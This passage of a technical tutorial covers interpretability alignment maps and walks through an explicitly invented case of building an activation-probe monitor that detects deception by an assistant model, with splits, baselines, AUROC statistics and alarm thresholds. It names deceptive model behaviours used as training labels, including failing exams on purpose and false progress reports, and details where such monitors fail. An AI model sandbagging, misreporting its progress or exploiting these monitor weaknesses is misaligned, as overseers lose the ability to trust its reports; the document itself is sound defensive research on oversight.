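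Nothing in the definition requires that restriction. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without it, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves the task. They make five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
3. At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
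4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
5. The network solves the task.

The second assumption lets φ identify the exact input from the activation, and the third lets it map any swapped combination to an activation that produces the required output. So φ can work like a lookup table for the algorithm, whatever the network does. Sutter and colleagues accept that the third assumption can fail in theory, and describe the map in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting.

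Their experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that can't do the task. In one task, a sentence introduces two people and the model has to name the one who receives something ("Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to"). The algorithm has one variable, the order of the names. An invertible neural network as φ gave perfect accuracy on Pythia language models with random weights, at every size from 31 to 410 million parameters. The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but the neural map was almost perfect throughout training. Rotations came close to perfect accuracy only on the fully trained model.

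The result had limits in practice. On a separate task about whether pairs of vectors were equal, one of three proposed algorithms stayed near 50% with every map, apparently because even the neural map was too small. The neural map also failed on the name task when the test sentences used names absent from training.

That failure supports the main reply. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, connect the problem to an old dispute in philosophy. If a physical system implements a computation whenever some mapping exists between their states, then almost everything implements almost any computation, so we need a stricter rule for which mappings to allow. They argue that the best way to approach this question is through generalisation and prediction. A lookup table fitted to one set of names predicts nothing about others. Sutter and colleagues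 also stress generalisation, but they point out that their maps generalised to new sentences with familiar names, so an ordinary held-out test is too weak.

Other researchers include the limit in their definitions. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) allows only linear maps of bounded size, but notes that several alignments may still fit. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that an exact match under interventions does not show where in the network each variable is represented.

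### How a linear map can invent a variable

The problem remains even if φ is restricted to linear maps. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained maps for a rule that English does not have, in which masculine subjects take "is" and feminine subjects take "are". A map only slightly more flexible than a rotation made the language model Pythia-1B behave as if it followed this rule.

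A two-coordinate example shows how. Let g be −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", in a direction that has no effect on the verb. Let n control the verb, with positive values giving "are", and let n be −1 for both sentences because both subjects are singular. Now choose the mapped coordinates

z₁ = g and z₂ = n − 2g

This is an invertible linear map. For "man", z₂ is 1. If we replace z₁ with its value of 1 from the "woman" sentence and keep z₂ at 1, n becomes 3 and the model writes "are". The model never uses gender to choose the verb, so the map created this link between them. A rotation could raise n by at most 1 here, which only just reaches the boundary, but the paper proves that rotations can also create such links under stricter conditions.

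The same thing happened with a variable that researchers had seriously proposed, which is whether to carry a one when adding. Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy. Rotations had failed to find the carry variable in the model, but the slightly more flexible map could change an answer from 91 to 81 by swapping it. When Sutter, Yao and colleagues deleted the two dimensions that the map used, the model still got 98.8% right. This suggests that the model does not need those dimensions to add, though it isn't conclusive because models can sometimes compensate for a deletion.

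Makelov and colleagues had described a related illusion in 2024, using directions that later layers ignore. Wu and colleagues replied that using such directions does not by itself make an explanation false. The gender example is harder to defend, because English verbs don't depend on the subject's gender. It also suggests checking whether the direction that separates the inputs lines up with the direction that changes the output. The two were at right angles in the invented cases, but could line up for real agreement between singular and plural subjects and their verbs.

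### Matching the map to the purpose

Neuroscientists face a similar choice when they relate brain recordings to stimuli or to the activations of artificial networks. Most have used linear maps, but as datasets grew, they began to debate whether they could learn anything from nonlinear ones. Ivanova and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond linear regression*, argue that research goals cannot be neatly divided into those that need a linear map and those that allow a nonlinear one, and recommend estimating a map's complexity instead. A nonlinear map can be smaller than a linear one. For example, at the sizes above, an MLP with 64 hidden units between two 4,096-coordinate spaces has about 530,000 weights, and an unrestricted linear map has 32 times as many.

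To move a monitor to a new model, the team can use whichever map gives the best results on labelled examples from that model, and a ridge-penalised linear map is the sensible first choice. An auditor who claims that two models represent deception alike, or that a network follows an algorithm, needs to set the same limit in advance and make the same comparison with an untrained network as for a probe. The auditor should also test the map on names, topics and scenarios that were not used to fit it.

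## A worked selection, from 300 labels to a monitor

The case in this section and its results are invented, but the formulas and the named studies are real. A team wants a deception monitor for an assistant model whose activations have 4,096 coordinates, and will accept false alarms on 1% of ordinary conversations. It has 300 labelled transcripts, half deceptive and half honest.

The transcripts come from six sources. Five have 40 transcripts each: role-play scripts, sales talks, exams the model was told to fail, a bluffing game, and false progress reports. Each of these five has ten scenarios in four reworded versions, and all versions of a scenario share a label. The sixth source has 100 separate agent tasks and most resembles the traffic the monitor will process. The team also has many unlabelled ordinary conversations.

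Half the transcripts from each source are deceptive, so a probe can't get the label right just by recognising the source. Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, fine-tuned five models on correct or incorrect answers. Fine-tuning alone changed the activations enough for probes to detect it with an AUROC of about 0.99, whatever the training data contained. If all the deceptive transcripts came from a fine-tuned model and all the honest ones from the original, a probe could score almost perfectly without detecting deception.

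### Splitting by source

The team first sets the agent tasks aside. It then trains on four of the other five sources and tests on the fifth, rotating until each has been the test source once. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, argue that data must be split by whatever will be new when the model is in use. The team splits by source because the monitor will have to detect deception in situations that none of the training sources cover.

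*The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb et al., 2017) shows how splitting records at random can inflate a classifier's accuracy. In its example, two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two people with Parkinson's disease walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Each person contributes ten identical records. If the records are split at random between training and test sets, a classifier can recognise each person by their speed and diagnose everyone correctly. If each person's records are all kept in the same set, its accuracy is about 50%.

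These are the team's AUROCs with both kinds of split, with the five test sources averaged in the last column:

| Readout | Random split | Split by source |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, last token | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Logistic regression, weak penalty, last token | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Logistic regression, strong penalty, last token | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| Classifier that reads only the words | 0.91 | 0.68 |
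| Logistic regression, strong penalty, mean over the reply | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| The same on 50 principal components | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| MLP on 50 principal components | 0.98 | 0.85 |

With a random split, the team would have chosen the MLP. Splitting by source removed its lead, which suggests the MLP had mostly learned to recognise reworded scenarios. *Refnd* (2026) reports a similar result for models that predict how well peptides kill bacteria. With a random split, predictions correlated with the measured values at 0.664 for an MLP and 0.599 for a linear model. With a split that kept similar peptides together, both correlations fell to about 0.51, with the linear model slightly ahead.

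Hai and Li recommend the gap between the two splits as an easy way to measure leakage. In their data, the gap was at most 0.011, because they crossed every context with every group. The team's gaps were 0.06 to 0.23, which is a reason to ignore the random split from here on. Readers often can't make this check on published results. *The Neighbour's Label* (2026) surveyed 78 studies that predict the next act in a dialogue, and 22 of them did not clearly state what unit they split by.

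Grouping by too small a unit can also miss the problem. Zolfaghari's probes lost less than 0.02 AUROC when all answers to a question stayed on the same side of the split, but fell to near chance on paraphrased questions.

### Linear probes and their baselines

The team starts with the difference of means, which has no settings to tune, and then tries logistic regression with six penalties. The strong penalty beats the weak one by 0.05. This is plausible for activations, because *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) found that the best penalty for raw activations was 100 times as strong as the best one for sparse autoencoder features.

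Choosing the penalty on the test source would overstate the probe's performance. For each test source, the team therefore compares the six penalties by holding out each of the other four sources in turn, then refits on all four with the best penalty. That takes 5 × (4 × 6 + 1) = 125 fits, which is quick for a linear probe. The team must also compute any scaling of the activations from the training sources alone.

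Next, the team compares the probe with the text-only classifier, which uses word and word-pair frequencies, as in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*. The classifier's 0.68 is well below the probe's 0.82, so the activations seem to add information beyond word frequencies. If the classifier had reached 0.81, the team should have suspected that particular words identified the deceptive transcripts. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found a gap of only 0.01 to 0.03 for probes on Gemma-3-12B. McKenzie and colleagues, by contrast, found that a word-frequency classifier did significantly worse than their attention probe at detecting high-stakes conversations.

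A second baseline is to ask the model whether the transcript is deceptive and compare its scores for "Yes" and "No". The team gets 0.79. Tillman and Mossing found this baseline strong when labels were few, though probes could beat it with enough training data. They got the best results from few labels by adding such a question and probing the last token. The team decides against adding a question because the monitor has to run on every conversation without processing extra tokens.

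Finally, the team shuffles the labels, giving all four versions of a scenario the same random label, and repeats the whole procedure 50 times. When the team splits the data by source, the average AUROC is 0.50, as expected. When it splits the data at random, the average is 0.88, because the probe memorises scenarios in training and other versions of them appear in the test set. An average clearly above 0.5 with the source split would suggest a mistake in the code or scenarios that appear in more than one source.

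### Pooling, projection and an MLP

Averaging over the reply raises the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.86, which is plausible if the evidence is spread across many tokens. The team then fits a PCA on 5,000 ordinary conversations and keeps 50 components. The linear probe's score stays the same, so the projection seems safe.

The team tunes the MLP as much as the linear probe, with six combinations of width and weight decay chosen in the same way. They train each combination with five random seeds and average the scores. The averaged MLP scores 0.85 and the linear probe 0.86. Single MLP runs range from 0.82 to 0.87, so reporting only the best one would have made the MLP look better than the linear probe.

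That difference is far too small to rank them. The average over five sources would have a standard error of about 0.03 if all 40 transcripts in each source were independent, and about 0.06 if the four versions of a scenario were practically copies. Baygin and colleagues make the same point with 600 recordings from 30 people, which count as only 30 independent units for a claim about new people.

The linear probe's scores also vary across the five sources, from 0.94, 0.91, 0.88 and 0.83 down to 0.74 for the false progress reports. A new source could easily be as hard as that one. Before going further, the team should read the progress reports that the probe misranks, since they may contain mislabelled transcripts or a kind of deception that the other sources lack.

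The five pairs of scores aren't independent because their training sets overlap, which violates an assumption of the paired t-test. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, simulated comparisons between equally good models. With ten folds, the ordinary test gave a false positive about 19% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Repeating the cross-validation 30 times raised this to 77%, because the test counts every repetition as new data.

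Zeng and colleagues consider the corrected resampled t-test a reasonable choice for small samples. It assumes that the correlation between folds equals the share of the data in each fold. With five folds, this makes the standard error 1.5 times as large as in the ordinary t-test. Their own test, SHARP, controls false positives more reliably, but it runs cross-validation separately on two halves of the data, and the team has too few scenarios for that.

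### Learning curves

A learning curve shows whether more labels would change the choice. Like Tillman and Mossing, the team keeps the test data fixed and trains on smaller and smaller subsets. It removes whole scenarios and averages over 20 random subsets of each size.

| Training labels | Linear probe | MLP |
|---|---|---|
| 32, from four sources | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 64, from four sources | 0.81 | 0.75 |
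| 80, from two sources | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| 160, from four sources | 0.86 | 0.85 |

From 64 to 160 labels, the MLP gains 0.10 and the linear probe 0.05, so the MLP might overtake the linear probe with more labels. The team should repeat the comparison when it has them. If both curves had been flat, more transcripts of the same kind would probably have helped neither. Both readouts also do better with 64 labels from four sources than with 80 from two, so the next labels should come from new sources.

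### Comparing the finalists on the agent tasks

Before looking at the sixth source, the team writes down its two finalists, the linear probe on 50 components and the average of five MLPs. It trains both on all 200 transcripts from the first five sources and tests each once on the 100 agent tasks. The linear probe has an AUROC of 0.90, and the MLP average has 0.92.

Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give a formula for the standard error of an AUROC A measured on n₊ positives and n₋ negatives:

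SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₊ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₋ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₊n₋)

Q₁ is the chance that two random deceptive transcripts both score higher than a random honest one, and Q₂ is the chance that one deceptive transcript scores higher than two honest ones. They are approximately

Q₁ = A / (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A)

For A = 0.90, these are 0.818 and 0.853. With 50 transcripts in each class,

SE² = (0.09 + 49 × 0.0082 + 49 × 0.0426) / 2,500 ≈ 0.00103

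so the standard error is 0.032, and a 95% interval runs from about 0.84 to 0.96. The approximation works well in practice. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* compared it on 40 real datasets with DeLong's method, which uses the actual scores, and found close agreement.

The MLP's standard error is 0.029. If the team had tested the two readouts on separate sets of transcripts, the difference of 0.02 would have a standard error of √(0.032² + 0.029²) = 0.043, more than twice the difference. Hanley and McNeil calculate that detecting a true difference between 0.900 and 0.925 with 80% probability would require 960 positives and 960 negatives for each readout.

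Both readouts scored the same transcripts, however, so a paired test is possible. An honest transcript that sounds evasive will probably get a high score from both, which lowers both AUROCs and hardly affects the difference. *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests* gives the variance of the difference as

Var(A₁ − A₂) = Var(A₁) + Var(A₂) − 2 Cov(A₁, A₂)

If the two estimates have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error falls from 0.043 to 0.020. With the same correlation, the calculation that gave 960 transcripts per class would give about 195.

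A bootstrap takes the correlation into account without a formula. *pROC*, an R package, draws a new sample of positives and negatives with replacement, calculates both AUROCs on it and records the difference. It repeats this 2,000 times by default. The team's 95% interval for the MLP's advantage would run from about −0.02 to 0.06. Even the paired test gives no clear evidence that the MLP is better, so the team chooses the linear probe.

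Neither calculation includes the variation between sources, and the agent tasks are only one source. The test also compares two particular sets of fitted weights. Kramár and colleagues instead measured how often the selected run of one design would beat the selected run of another. Their two strongest designs were tied, with one beating the other in 51% of bootstrap samples, but both beat the linear probes in every sample.

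### Setting the threshold

To set the 1% threshold, the team takes a batch of ordinary conversations and finds the score that 1% of them exceed. The labelled transcripts are a poor basis for this threshold. Only 150 of them are honest, so 1% would be one or two transcripts, and the honest transcripts don't resemble ordinary traffic. A few of the ordinary conversations might be deceptive, but too few to shift the threshold much.

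It then checks the threshold on 300 fresh conversations that reviewers have confirmed as honest. Three of them trigger the alarm, a rate of 1%, but Clopper and Pearson's exact method (1934) gives a 95% interval of about 0.2% to 2.9%. At a true rate of 0.2%, three or more false alarms would occur only 2.5% of the time, as would three or fewer at a true rate of 2.9%. The Wilson interval, which *The Neighbour's Label* uses, is almost the same, at 0.3% to 2.9%. Even zero false alarms in 300 would only show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 1%.

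The remedy is more honest conversations, which are cheap. With 100 false alarms in 10,000, the interval narrows to about 0.8% to 1.2%.

At this threshold, the linear probe catches 15 of the 50 deceptive agent tasks, or 30%, with an interval of 18% to 45%. An AUROC of 0.90 would give about this rate if the scores in both classes were Gaussian with equal spread. The MLP catches 18. The two differ on nine deceptive tasks, and the MLP catches six of those. If each were equally likely to be the one that catches a task on which they differ, the MLP would catch at least six of the nine about 25% of the time.

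### What 1% means over a million conversations

Suppose the monitor reads a million conversations, catches 30% of the deceptive ones and flags 1% of the honest ones:

| Deceptive conversations | Caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 3,000 | 9,900 | 23% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 300 | 9,990 | 2.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30 | 9,999 | 0.3% |

How common deception is barely affects the number of false alarms, but it largely determines the share of alarms that are correct. The team's first check had three false alarms in 300, which is compatible with about 2,000 to 29,000 false alarms per million conversations.

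At five minutes per alarm, a person would need more than 800 hours to review 10,000 false alarms. If deception occurs in one conversation in 1,000 and the team wants half of its alarms to be correct, the false-positive rate has to be about 0.03% at the same detection rate. Verifying that rate takes about 10,000 honest conversations with no false alarms. A stricter threshold would also catch less deception, so it makes more sense to keep the 1% threshold and have a language model recheck the flagged conversations.

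### Signs of common mistakes

| Mistake | Signs |
|---|---|
| Leakage between splits | A random split gives a much higher AUROC than a split by source. Shuffled scenario labels score above 0.5. A text classifier does nearly as well as the probe. |
| Tuning on the test set | The team has scored many designs on the test source. Each revision improves the test result but not the results on other sources. The next new source gives a clearly lower score. |
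| A drifting threshold | The share of ordinary conversations that trigger an alarm changes from week to week, or jumps after a model update or a change in users. The AUROC on the old test set stays the same. |
| Counting copies as evidence | Error bars shrink when the team adds seeds, repeated splits or reworded transcripts, although it has no new scenarios. |

A drop in AUROC after removing overlapping cases can be due to chance rather than leakage. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, 68% of the test cases shared a source rule with the training data. Testing only on cases from other rules left the overall AUROC at about 0.96, but in one of 19 domains it fell from 0.909 to 0.731. Only 31 cases remained in that domain, so the Hanley–McNeil formula gives the lower figure a standard error of 0.09. Across 19 domains, one fall of about two standard errors could well be chance.

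Tuning on the test set can show a gain where there is none. If the team scored 20 equally good readouts on the agent tasks and kept the best, that readout's measured AUROC would be about 0.03 too high on average, assuming the same correlation of 0.8 between the estimates. That is more than the difference between the finalists. Hai and Li found a similar problem with significance tests. In simulations with no signal, 24 uncorrected tests gave at least one false positive 83% to 95% of the time.

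Kramár and colleagues reduced this risk by drawing their validation and test data from different distributions. For example, they set the threshold using ordinary prompts that had nothing to do with coding, but the ordinary prompts in the test set were all about coding.

To check whether the threshold has drifted, the team can count the alarms in 10,000 ordinary conversations each week. If the true alarm rate is 1%, the count should usually be between 80 and 120, and 130 would be about three standard deviations above the expected 100. A count above the usual range could mean more deception or a change in ordinary traffic, so someone should read a sample of the flagged conversations before resetting the threshold.

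### Evidence that would justify a neural readout

Suppose the team later collects 100 transcripts from each of 12 new sources. It adds eight sources to the training data, for a total of 1,100 labels, and keeps four for testing. The team can't test on the agent tasks again, because it has already used them to choose between readouts.

The linear probe now has an AUROC of 0.90 on the four test sources, and its learning curve has been flat since 600 labels. The MLP has reached 0.94 and is still improving. With 200 test transcripts in each class and the same correlation as before, the difference of 0.04 is four times its paired standard error of about 0.01. The MLP scores higher on all four sources. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it detects 90 of the 200 deceptive transcripts, compared with 60 for the linear probe.

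Before switching to the MLP, the team should check whether a linear probe could do as well, by trying linear probes at several other layers and retraining the MLP without its ReLU. If all of these stay near 0.90, the evidence favours the MLP. If the MLP without its ReLU also reaches 0.94, the team should instead improve how it trains its linear probe.

The size of the gain matters as well as its certainty. With ten times as many test transcripts, a difference of 0.005 could be statistically clear even if the MLP caught almost no additional deception. If the MLP's whole advantage comes from one source, the team should first find out how that source differs, since adding a few similar examples to the linear probe's training data might close the gap.
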